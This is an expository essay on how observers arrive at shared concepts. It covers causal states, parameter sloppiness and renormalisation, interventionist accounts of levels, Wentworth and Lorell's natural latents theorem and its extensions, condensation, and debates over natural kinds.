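If she knows the state, her average uncertainty about the next symbol is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.67 bits, compared with 0.92 bits if she treats all pasts alike. Remembering the state therefore reduces her uncertainty by about 0.25 bits. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies* gives the same three figures for this process, which is used there to test a method for studying how layers stack in crystals.

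Another observer might remember the last two symbols instead of one. She will have three equally common states, 00, 10 and 01, which take log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits to store. But her predictions after 00 are the same as her predictions after 10, so the extra memory doesn't improve them. If she merges those two states, she gets A and B.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that this holds in general. No summary of the past predicts better than the causal states, and the current causal state can be worked out from any summary that predicts equally well. This is because a group that mixes pasts from two causal states gives only an average of their two forecasts, and averaging different forecasts increases uncertainty, as it did when the observer treated all pasts alike. The causal states are therefore the only summary that predicts as well as possible with the least memory, apart from differences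 that have zero probability.

So two observers who record the same symbols, predict them as well as possible and remember no more than that requires will end up with the same states, though they may name them differently. They don't need similar brains or a shared sense of likeness. This is a much stronger reason to expect agreement than any argument from overall resemblance, but its assumptions are also strong. The observers must record the same things and know the right probabilities, whereas real observers have to estimate the probabilities from limited data. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assumed that the probabilities stay the same over time, which excludes the kind of change that "grue" describes.

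The most recent symbols don't always reveal the causal state. Suppose another source always produces 1s in unbroken runs of even length. It also has two causal states: after an even number of 1s either symbol may come next, and after an odd number another 1 must follow. An observer who arrives in the middle of a long run can't tell which state the source is in until a 0 appears. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls the observer's states while she is still working this out "transient", because she never returns to them. Two observers who arrived at different times would agree on the source's state from the first 0 they both saw.

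### Why physics often permits short summaries

The theorem guarantees that causal states exist, but there may be a huge number of them. In physics, though, a few quantities are often enough for prediction, and diffusion is a simple case that shows why.

Two kinds of particle hop at random along a line of numbered sites, starting from site 0. At each step, a particle of the first kind moves one site left or right with equal probability. A particle of the second kind stays where it is three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves two sites left or right with equal probability. Anyone who sees one step can tell them apart. But for both kinds, the movement per step has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After 10,000 steps, each has an almost perfectly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 100 sites. An observer who saw only the final positions of particles of one kind would need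 to see more than a billion of them to have good evidence of which kind they were.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied this effect with Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a parameter θ alters the probabilities of the observations x:

F(θ) = Σ p(x|θ) (∂ ln p(x|θ) / ∂θ)².

When a model has several parameters, the same calculation shows which combinations of them matter. Researchers call a combination stiff if changing it slightly has a large effect on the predictions, and sloppy if changing it has hardly any effect. In a diffusion model with a separate rate for each possible hop, all the rates matter for predicting a single step. After many steps, the predictions depend almost entirely on the average drift and the rate of spread, along with the rate at which particles appear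 or vanish if their number can change.

The other example was the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At its critical temperature, the model has aligned patches of every size. The interactions between the magnets can take many forms, each with its own parameter. But when an observer sees only a sparse sample of the magnets near that temperature, just two combinations of the parameters remain important, one that acts like the temperature and one that acts like an external magnetic field.

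Physicists had already explained such results by renormalisation. They divide the grid into small blocks, replace each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the block does, and calculate how the new magnets must interact to give the same large-scale behaviour. Then they repeat the procedure. Most differences between systems' interactions shrink with each repetition. Near the critical point of the Ising model, only differences in temperature and magnetic field grow. This explains why some magnets and fluids obey the same laws near their critical points despite having very different molecules.

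*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing the description of a system's state from compressing its parameters. An observer can compress the state of a gas by keeping its temperature and discarding the positions of its molecules. Compressing the parameters means that she can be wrong about how the molecules interact and still predict the large-scale behaviour. This helps explain how people with different theories of matter can arrive at the same large-scale quantities. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot correctly concluded that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the two temperatures between which it works, even though he mistakenly thought of heat as a fluid that is never created or destroyed.

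Machta and colleagues found a similar hierarchy of stiff and sloppy combinations in models from many other sciences. This evidence is less direct, because researchers choose a model's parameters and their units, and changing the units can make a parameter look more or less important. Members of the same group later used geometric methods that depend less on such choices, and reviewed those methods in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015). But scientists may also tend to model things that are easy to summarise, so published models may not be typical of the world.

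Shalizi and Moore could not explain why temperature is useful for almost every material, while other good summary variables work for only a few. Conservation of energy is probably part of the answer. Collisions between molecules quickly destroy most information about how a gas started out, but they can only move energy around, so the average energy density of the gas remains informative long after the other details are lost.

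### When detail makes no difference to an effect

People want summaries to help them change what happens as well as predict it. A barometer reading is a good guide to rain, but moving the needle won't stop the rain. Someone who wants to change what happens needs to know which details make a difference when she intervenes.

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) called details conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing them makes no difference once certain other factors are fixed. The details may matter a great deal when those factors are not fixed. In a standard example, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets pecks at a scarlet one. Changing the target from scarlet to green would stop the pecking, so the exact shade is relevant. But if the target remains red, changing it to crimson makes no difference. Redness thus screens off the exact shade from the pecking, and "red" is a better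 summary of the cause than "scarlet".

Some familiar summaries fail this test, including total cholesterol, which doctors used to rely on heavily. It combines low-density cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, with high-density cholesterol, which does not. Two patients with the same total can therefore face different risks, and the effect of raising someone's total depends on which kind increases. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines pointed out in 2004 that a question about the effect of changing such a total has no single answer.

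Woodward treats talk of levels as a way of saying which details are conditionally irrelevant to which effects, rather than as a description of layers of reality. *Autonomy generalised* develops this view and allows a higher-level description to be only partly independent of the details beneath it. For example, predicting a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume also requires knowing the number of molecules, but usually not where each one is.

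Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argued that Woodward's approach doesn't select the right level, because it favours explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. A complete physics of the pigeon's atoms would seem to answer more questions about what the pigeon would have done in other circumstances than any claim about redness. Woodward replied that an explanation has to show how the effect depends on the cause, so a derivation that exists only in principle doesn't count. In the 1950s, Richard Feynman remarked that he did not understand superconductivity, even though he had helped create the theory that describes how electrons behave.

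This reply works for human scientists, but it leaves open what observers who could calculate far more would do. They might follow every atom of the pigeon and never need a concept of red. Still, if they changed the target from scarlet to crimson, they would find, as we do, that the pigeon kept pecking. How much observers can calculate affects whether a word for red is useful to them, but not whether the shade makes a difference to the pecking.

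### Where good summaries do not exist

Some systems have no summary that is both short and accurate. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Each step removes the number's first binary digit and moves the others up one place. Someone who knows the first ten binary digits can say for each of the next ten readings whether the number is above or below one half, but beyond that she can only guess. She loses one prediction for each digit she forgets, and two observers who remembered different digits could predict different things.

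An observer's past measurements can also lose all their predictive value. Shalizi and Moore give the example of someone who measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year. Between measurements, the motion of the molecules mixes everything so thoroughly that the last readings are useless for predicting the next ones. All pasts then belong to a single causal state, which two observers would agree on but could not learn anything from. The same measurements taken a fraction of a second apart could have been very informative.

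Some materials fall between these extremes and need a very large number of variables. In a spin glass, some pairs of magnetic atoms tend to align and others tend to oppose each other, and no arrangement satisfies all of these tendencies. The material therefore has a great many nearly stable arrangements, and moving from one to another can take anywhere from a moment to geological ages. A physicist can still predict how the material will change by tracking the probability of each of these arrangements, though which ones she can ignore depends on how long she plans to watch.

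A system may have excellent summaries for some cases but no summary that works for all of them. Players of the Game of Life can predict a lone glider as far ahead as they like. But the game can also imitate any computer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. So no method can determine, for every starting arrangement, whether all the squares will eventually turn off, and for some arrangements a player can only run the game and watch.

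## When two observers' summaries must agree

Two observers can agree on every prediction and still explain what they see with different unobserved things, as in Quine's equivalent theories. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when one observer can be sure that her concepts appear in any explanation the other might use.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, put forward in 2020 and 2021. He conjectured that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away, that many kinds of mind would learn to track the small part that does, and that everyday human concepts such as *tree* consist largely of that part. He wanted to know whether an AI system would form concepts that people could recognise.

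*Tulip* and *sunflower* seem to be concepts of this sort. *A visual guide to natural latents* suggests that anyone given a mixed bunch of the two flowers would see two kinds, even without knowing botany. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people have candidate groupings in advance, but those groupings might come from human brains rather than the flowers.

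The telephone theorem, one of Wentworth's early results, concerns information that passes through a long chain of steps, like a whispered message in the children's game. In the long run, each piece of information either survives further steps almost perfectly or disappears, so a distant observer can learn only about quantities that survive. An earlier online post, also called *Natural Latents*, introduced a framework that generalised such results and could handle approximation, which the previous results mostly could not.

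### Two observers and two observed parts

Wentworth and Lorell call their observers Alice and Bob. Both are Bayesians, meaning they assign probabilities to everything and revise them by the rules of probability. Each has a model of the same two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, which the observer does not observe directly but uses to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. In the example of the bag of two coins, the tosses are the observed parts and the coin's identity is a latent variable.

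The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on what the two parts are.
- Each observer's latent variable screens off the two parts from each other.

The last condition is called mediation. In symbols, a latent variable Λ mediates if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

A second condition, redundancy, requires that an observer can work out the latent variable from either part alone:

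H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The colour of a bicycle frame is redundant across patches of a photograph if any patch that shows the frame reveals it. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if M mediates between the two parts and R is redundant across them, anyone who knows M can work out R.

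To see why, suppose R could still be either 0 or 1 once M is known. Since X₁ and X₂ each reveal R on their own, each would sometimes indicate 0 and sometimes 1. But X₁ and X₂ vary independently once M is fixed, so X₁ would sometimes indicate 0 while X₂ indicated 1. That is impossible, because both always give the true value of R. So M determines R.

The result degrades gracefully when the conditions hold only approximately:

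H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, the information that the parts still give about each other once M is known. The other two are the redundancy errors. If all three are small, M nearly determines R.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so every other mediator contains all the information in it, and it contains all the information in any other redundant variable. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts must therefore determine each other.

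### When Alice can guarantee a translation

Alice wants to be sure that she could work out her latent variable from Bob's, without knowing which one he uses. She can be sure of this if hers is a natural latent, because natural latents are redundant, Bob's variable is assumed to be a mediator, and a mediator determines any redundant variable.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use any variable that mediates, and X₁ itself is one, because once he knows X₁, learning about X₂ tells him nothing more about X₁. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, she must be able to work out her latent variable from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so she must be able to work it out from X₂ alone. Her variable is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is a natural latent.

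The same argument applies to successive scientific theories. If a new theory reproduces the old theory's correct predictions about two parts of the world, and its variables explain how those parts are related, then any natural latent of the old theory has a counterpart in the new one. This would help explain why physicists kept the concept of temperature when they stopped thinking of heat as a fluid.

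### A shared number and a noisy copy

Suppose two newspapers print the same winning lottery number, A. The first also prints a crossword, B, and the second a different crossword, C, and all three are independent. Then X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C). Either newspaper reveals A, and a reader who knows A learns nothing about one crossword from the other, so A is the natural latent. If Bob's latent variable is the whole first newspaper, it includes the lottery number as well as a crossword he doesn't need.

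Noise can rule out an exact natural latent. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss, and let X₂ be a clerk's copy of it, which is wrong one time in a hundred. An exact natural latent would have to be computable from the toss alone and from the copy alone, with the same answer every time. Since heads is sometimes copied as tails and tails as heads, the answer would have to be the same for all four combinations of toss and copy. Only a constant satisfies this, and a constant is not a natural latent here because it leaves unexplained all 0.92 bits of information that the toss and the copy share.

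The toss itself is a good approximate summary. It mediates exactly, and someone who sees only the copy has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. But if the clerk makes a mistake one time in ten, that uncertainty rises to 0.47 bits, while a constant leaves 0.53 bits unexplained, so neither works well as a shared concept. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) notes that an observer can always copy either part or use a constant, and take whichever has the smallest error.

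An exact natural latent exists when some quantity has the same value whichever part an observer computes it from, and the parts are independent once she knows that value. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates this to two older measures of shared information. Peter Gács and János Körner's measure is the most information observers could compute identically from either part alone. Aaron Wyner's is the least information a mediator must contain. Mutual information always lies between the two, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. For the newspapers, each equals the entropy of the lottery number. For the clerk who makes one mistake in a hundred, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, mutual information is 0.92 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.99 bits.

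### Coin flips and gases

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, an observer named Carol flips a coin whose bias she does not know, and she initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the more common side, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the batches. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches will usually have the same median unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

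If both redundancy errors are that large, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the median, for someone who knows the bias, to about 0.12 bits. Since Carol can read the first median from the first batch, one of the errors is zero and the limit falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, reasonably close to that limit.

The median is not itself a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that. It shows whether heads outnumbered tails in the first batch, but doesn't distinguish 510 heads from 900.

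Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is a gas in a closed container that has settled to a uniform temperature. Even a small region contains a vast number of molecules, so any such region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once an observer knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about the motions of molecules in one region from the exact motions of those in a distant region. Temperature should therefore be close to a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give this argument informally, without calculating the errors.

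The example works only if each region contains many molecules. An estimate of temperature from the energy of a million molecules is typically off by less than 0.1 per cent, but an estimate from one molecule is off by about 80 per cent. Two observers who treated each molecule as a separate part would not find temperature redundant.

The parts can also be the same system at two times. A quantity that stays constant while everything else gets thoroughly mixed is then an approximate natural latent. The energy of an isolated gas is an example.

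### The cost of noise

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how closely a natural latent can be approximated when Alice and Bob watch the same room through different cameras. It simplifies each camera feed to a bell-shaped random variable and lets the latent variable contain randomness of its own. The redundancy error here is the amount that one feed adds to what an observer already knows about the latent variable from the other. If the correlation between the feeds is ρ, with ρ less than 1, the smallest possible error for a latent variable that mediates exactly is

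½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for each observer.

| Correlation ρ | Information the feeds share (bits) | Smallest redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 |

The error grows towards half a bit as the feeds become more alike. It drops to zero only when they are identical, because either feed can then serve as the latent variable. But the shared information grows without limit, so the error becomes an ever smaller fraction of it. The observers can reduce the error by leaving some of the shared information unexplained. In one of the post's examples, leaving out 7 per cent cuts the error by 40 per cent.

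Carol's coin has the same half-bit error. However long her two batches are, the second doubles her data about the bias, which halves the variance of her estimate and adds half a bit of information. More data will let two observers agree on more and more digits of the bias, but it will not make the exact bias redundant.

### What the theorem leaves open

The coin and the gas are unusually simple examples. Nobody has shown that everyday concepts such as *chair* or *friendship* are natural latents, even approximately, and the theorem does not imply that every pair of observed parts has one worth knowing about. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist.

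The theorem also does not imply that observers will use natural latents when they exist. It guarantees only that Bob has the information. If his latent variable is the whole first newspaper, he may never have thought of the lottery number as a separate thing, and Alice may struggle to find it there. Wentworth and Lorell expect that observers with limited memory or bandwidth will tend to use natural latents because they are the smallest mediators, and that observers who cannot rely on any single source will use them because they are redundant. This is plausible, but they offer it as intuition and have not proved it.

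The assumption that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts is also strong. Suppose a house has two rooms upstairs and two downstairs, and each floor has its own thermostat, set independently of the other. If the observers divide the house into east and west halves, they can learn both temperatures from either half, so the natural latent is the pair of temperatures, which gives them two concepts. If they divide it into upstairs and downstairs, the parts are independent and the natural latent is a constant, which gives them no concepts.

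Observers who share a natural latent share its information, but the theorem does not guarantee that they share a sense of which values are similar. Alice might list the possible temperatures from coldest to hottest, while Bob gives them code names in no particular order. They could translate with a table, but Bob's names would not show him which temperatures are close together.

It doesn't solve Goodman's riddle either, because people who project "green" and people who project "grue" do not make the same predictions.

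### Observers who almost agree

Real observers never have exactly the same probabilities, and a small difference in their predictions does not guarantee a small difference in their natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows this for one standard measure of the difference between predictions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits needed to record data with a code designed for the wrong probabilities.

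Suppose a channel takes in a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions then diverge by only about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits sent. But the million-bit message is a natural latent for Alice, while a constant, which contains no information, is a natural latent for Bob, each with an error of about a billionth of a bit.

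The post suggests several repairs. One is to use another measure of difference, and another is to assume a single true distribution that both observers are trying to learn. A third is to construct more robust natural latents by having each observer draw new values for the parts of the system from the probabilities she gives them. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's new latent variables still differ in how much information they contain, but the predictions they support for any given value differ by only about 100 bits on average. The post proves a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of parts increases.

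Some readers doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another thought a realistic observer would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis rather than blend them into one.

These replies seem right about the channel. Alice and Bob disagree about the most important fact about it, and using it once would settle the matter. If the output matched the input in all million places, Bob would abandon his view, since a million bits of evidence far outweigh 50 bits of prior doubt. The example is more troubling where observers cannot run such a test. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a participant acknowledges in a reply that the 2025 theorem is not robust when predictions agree only approximately, and mentions a version based on short programs as a partial workaround.

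### Latent variables with random parts

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser form of redundancy. It requires only that each observed part screens off the latent variable from the other part, so the latent variable may contain randomness that neither part reveals. They call such variables stochastic natural latents, and they call those that meet the strict condition deterministic natural latents. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) showed that deterministic natural latents are approximately unique.

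A reader's example uses the temperature in a bathroom, a mirror that may fog up and skin that may have goose pimples. Suppose that someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the skin by looking at the mirror, and that someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin. After seeing the mirror, she knows whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs, but not the exact temperature. That simpler variable is deterministic. The example works only if goose pimples appear or disappear at about the same temperature as the fog.

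If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, then an exact deterministic one does too, and this is easy to prove. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for a proof that the same holds approximately. In August, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in which the errors grew by a factor of at most about nine. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a mistake in an earlier result that the proof relied on, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it.

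The mistake concerned resampling. To resample a latent variable, an observer discards its value and draws a new one from the variable's probability distribution given just one of the observed parts. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that this could increase the redundancy errors by at most a fixed factor.

Very rare events can make the increase much larger. Suppose it rains on half of all days. The pavement is wet on every rainy day and on one dry day in a million, when somebody hoses it. A rainbow appears on one rainy day in a thousand and never on a dry day. Let the two observed parts be the rain and the pavement, and let the rainbow be the latent variable. If someone resamples the rainbow by looking only at the pavement, she will occasionally record one on a dry day, which reveals that the pavement was hosed. This resampling makes the total redundancy error about 14 times larger.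 If the hosing happens on one dry day in a trillion, the factor is about 28, and it has no upper limit.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* shows that the result does hold for another measure of difference, which can never exceed one bit and so gives less weight to such surprises. But a comment on the paper defends the original measure because it shows how much worse an observer does by using the wrong model.

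*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presents a proof of the original conjecture. Lorell spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof shows that for any two observed parts with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. A reader who had written his own statement of the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also covered his version.

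Other readers soon lowered the factor to 698 and then to 96, and one extended the result to any number of parts. Another calculation showed that the factor must be at least 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with an error of 0.001 bits guarantees that a deterministic one exists with an error below 0.1 bits. If the stochastic latent's error is 0.02 bits, the bound rises to almost 2 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a concept that contains only a bit or two. Nobody has yet produced a proof that explains why the result is true.

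It also matters that the theorem adds the errors together. In the example of the clerk who makes one mistake in a hundred, a stochastic latent could reveal the coin toss one time in a hundred and otherwise stay blank. It would explain 1 per cent of the shared information, with a redundancy error of about 0.0008 bits. A deterministic latent cannot be blank at random, so to explain at least as much it needs an error of 0.08 bits, a hundred times larger. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, produced this counterexample, and a reader who had hoped for a stronger theorem accepted it.

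### Dogs and atoms

Nobody can tell from the state of one atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. So if the observed parts are atoms, *dog* is not redundant and cannot be a natural latent. Larger parts help, since a blood sample contains the dog's DNA and most photographs of its head would show that it is a dog. But some systems may have no parts that are informative enough. The position of one arm of a tiny machine, for example, might be the same whether the machine is digging or travelling.

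One response is to require only that an observer can work out the latent variable when any single part is missing. The dog passes this weaker redundancy test, but the test is too lenient, because people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. It also admits variables that carry information only jointly. In the staircase lamp example, anyone who knows two of the three settings can work out the third, so a complete list of the settings passes the test without summarising anything.

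A more natural requirement would be that a small random sample of the atoms, perhaps 2 per cent, is enough to identify the dog. Researchers have not found a satisfactory version of this requirement. Someone could spread a secret code across the parts so that any 2 per cent of them revealed the code and a smaller sample revealed nothing about it. Each part would then have to hold an enormous amount of information, though.

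Another suggestion is to build concepts in layers, with molecules as latent variables over atoms, tissues over molecules and so on up to the dog. A third is to look for redundancy over time. Each frame of a film of a dog shows a dog, so *dog* is redundant across the frames even if it isn't across the atoms. Either approach might work, but both reintroduce the problem of division, because two observers would need to agree on the layers or on what counts as one frame.

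### Condensation

Often no single latent variable both mediates between all the observations and is redundant across them. Suppose a third newspaper also prints the lottery number, the first two share a crossword that the third doesn't carry, and each has its own editorial. Only the lottery number is redundant across all three, but it no longer mediates because the first two also share the crossword, so the three newspapers together have no natural latent.

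Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with cases like this. *Condensation*, Abram Demski's 2025 introduction to the theory, describes its aims and methods as similar to Wentworth's. An observer sorts her information into several latent variables and labels each one with the observed parts it helps to explain. Here she would have one variable for the lottery number, labelled with all three newspapers; one for the crossword, labelled with the first two; and one for each editorial.

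*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains how the theory scores such a scheme. For any set of observed parts, the observer adds up the information in every latent variable that contributes to them. The total can never be less than the entropy of the parts, and the scheme is perfect if the two are equal for every set. The newspaper scheme is perfect by this measure. To reconstruct the third newspaper, for example, she needs only the lottery number and the third editorial. If she had put everything into one large file, she would have to read the crossword and the other editorials too.

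Two perfect schemes for the same parts must agree on bundles of latent variables, though not necessarily on each variable. A bundle is a latent variable together with those that contribute to all the same parts and more. Each bundle in one scheme determines the corresponding bundle in the other. For example, Alice and Bob must agree on the crossword and the lottery number taken together, but they could differ on the crossword alone if Bob stored it in a code whose key is the lottery number. His version would be just as compact, but Alice could not read it without that number.

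Condensation is a more general theory that includes natural latents as a special case. The 2026 summary proves that anyone with a natural latent can construct a condensation from it, and that Wentworth and Lorell's result about two natural latents then follows from Eisenstat's. Conversely, a condensation gives the weaker kind of natural latent for any set of parts, and the full kind when no smaller group within the set shares anything extra.

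In a perfect condensation, an observer must be able to work out each latent variable from any one of the parts it helps to explain, so the theory does not by itself identify a dog from its atoms. The summary's main example is a set of 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A scheme with variables for the groups, the clusters and their common shape scores much better than one that generates all the points at once, but it is still imperfect because one point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster is. *Research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity* describes an almost perfect case, in which observers learn about a set of biased dice from repeated rolls, and calls for better examples.

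*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines shared concepts in terms of short programs instead of probabilities. It requires that an agent can recover any missing part of a concept from the other parts, as it can with the two switches and the lamp. Concepts compete to give the shortest description of new experience, and they can split, merge or shrink in the process, much as *planet* shrank when astronomers excluded Pluto. One agent can pass on a concept by sending a small seed from which another reconstructs it. The agents need a common procedure for this, so part of their agreement comes from convention rather than from the experience the concept describes.

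## How aims, senses and social practice choose among categories

The theorem about natural latents applies to observers who divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them. Cooks and botanists do not meet these conditions, because they want to know different things about the same plants. Many philosophers think the world contains far more groupings than anyone uses, and that people's aims, senses and institutions determine which ones become concepts.

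### Lilies, oaks and whales

The philosopher of biology John Dupré defended a view of this sort in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). At the time, botanists put lilies, onions and garlic in a single family, the Liliaceae, largely because of their flower structure. But florists need to distinguish lilies from onions, and cooks need to distinguish onions even from garlic. Dupré thought none of them was mistaken. He called his position promiscuous realism. It is realist because the plants are alike in these ways whether or not anyone cares, and promiscuous because there are many such likenesses and none is the only correct basis for classification.

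Botanists have moved onions and garlic to the amaryllis family, mainly on DNA evidence, to correct a mistake about which plants share a recent ancestor. Cooks and florists did not need to change their own categories, because they had made no claim about ancestry.

Biologists also classify species differently when they have different aims. Chakravartty notes in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism* that some group organisms by descent, others by ability to interbreed and others by ecological role. The bur oak and the swamp white oak of North America produce fertile hybrids where they grow side by side, so a biologist who went strictly by interbreeding would have reason to count them as one species. A forester choosing trees for a dry hillside would separate them, because bur oak survives drought much better. Some whiptail lizards are all female and reproduce without mating, so biologists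 can't use interbreeding to sort them into species, though they can use descent.

Dupré also denied that scientific categories are always better than everyday ones. Fishing crews once counted whales as fish, and the category helped them predict where an animal would live and how it would move. Zoologists separate whales from fish because whales have lungs and warm blood and produce milk. The narrower category supports more predictions about anatomy, since someone who knows only that an animal is a "fish" in the broad sense can't tell whether it will come up to breathe. Dupré could answer that the crews didn't need those predictions.

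These examples don't settle how deeply aims are involved. Chakravartty distinguishes *filtering*, in which people's interests lead them to some of the existing groupings, from *constituting*, in which those interests help make something a kind. A cook who learns to tell garlic from onions seems to be filtering, since the two plants contained different sulphur compounds before anyone cooked them. If all classification worked like this, strangers with different aims could start with different concepts and still come to understand each other's.

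### The coordination challenge

Realists usually identify natural kinds by looking at the categories of mature sciences. In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall argues that this creates a serious problem for them, because those categories depend partly on what scientists want to predict and explain. She cites Robin Hendry's suggestion that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have defined elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. This is plausible because deuterium reacts more slowly than ordinary hydrogen. Scientists who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might have classified them by density.

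According to realists, the natural kinds would have been the same whatever chemists cared about. Realists therefore need to explain why scientists' actual priorities led them to the right categories. Franklin-Hall calls this the coordination challenge. Without an explanation, the match looks like remarkable luck, although she admits she can't say how much. The amount of luck depends on how many ways of dividing the world were possible and how likely each was to be correct.

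A realist might reply that success corrects scientists' priorities, as it corrects their theories. Franklin-Hall answers by imagining two scientists with unusual aims. One wants to explain every detail of every individual, and so puts each in its own category. The other cares only about very coarse patterns and uses much broader categories than ours. In Franklin-Hall's view, both succeed by their own standards, so neither has reason to change. This seems right about the second scientist. But the first would predict badly, because someone who puts every horse in a separate category has no basis for expecting anything of the next horse. Success therefore rules out some ways of classifying but leaves many others open.

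Another possible reply is that the structure of the universe determines both which kinds are natural and what scientists care about. Franklin-Hall finds this hard to believe, because scientists' priorities come from a tangle of curiosity, practical needs and habits of perception. The universe would need an extraordinarily complicated structure to make all of these match the natural kinds.

Realists could instead work out what makes a kind natural from a philosophical principle, without relying on the categories of science. But philosophers' priorities influence the principles they accept. For example, those who are sure that biology is a mature science want its species to be natural kinds, so they tend to favour theories like Boyd's, which don't require natural kinds to have essences. Realists would then have to explain why these priorities led philosophers to the right principle.

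A realist who agrees with Dupré has a simpler answer. If there are very many natural kinds, scientists with almost any sensible priorities will find some of them, and they need no more luck than someone who points at a random page of a dictionary and lands on a word. This seems to me a good answer to the challenge, but a realist who accepts it must give up the idea that our sciences have found *the* natural kinds, and must still say which categories, if any, are not natural.

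### Inquirers with neighbouring aims

Franklin-Hall's own solution makes natural kinds depend partly on us, but not too much. She begins with the simple proposal that natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims. But if people's only aim were to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four objects would form a natural kind, which is absurd. Counting only the aims of accurate description, prediction and explanation avoids this result.

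Two features of the world make the resulting kinds fairly independent of exactly what people want to predict. First, properties occur in clusters, so inquirers who care about different properties often arrive at the same group. Second, some properties help to explain many different things. Nerve cells in a snail and in a seal's brain differ in many ways, but they all release chemical signals in response to chemical signals, and this helps to explain a great variety of behaviour. Scientists studying how seals balance and scientists studying how snails feed would both need the category *neuron*.

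Other properties cut across these clusters. Tooth wear depends on diet, so an animal's teeth can be worn more like those of another species in the same place than like those of a member of its own species living far away. Immune-system genes vary greatly within a species, and some human variants are closer to chimpanzee variants than to other human ones. If scientists had studied only the effects of such properties, different categories would have served them best. Franklin-Hall thinks it would be wrong to conclude that the natural kinds would also have been different.

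She therefore proposes that natural kinds are the categories that serve actual inquirers well and also serve most "neighbouring agents", inquirers whose aims and mental capacities differ somewhat from ours. She calls such categories bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them, just as all the liquid in a bottle passes through its neck. Biological species qualify, since they suit a wide range of questions about organisms, but groups with similar tooth wear probably don't. Nor do constellations, because sailors could have joined up the stars differently and navigated just as well, and neighbouring agents who grew up with those other patterns would prefer them.

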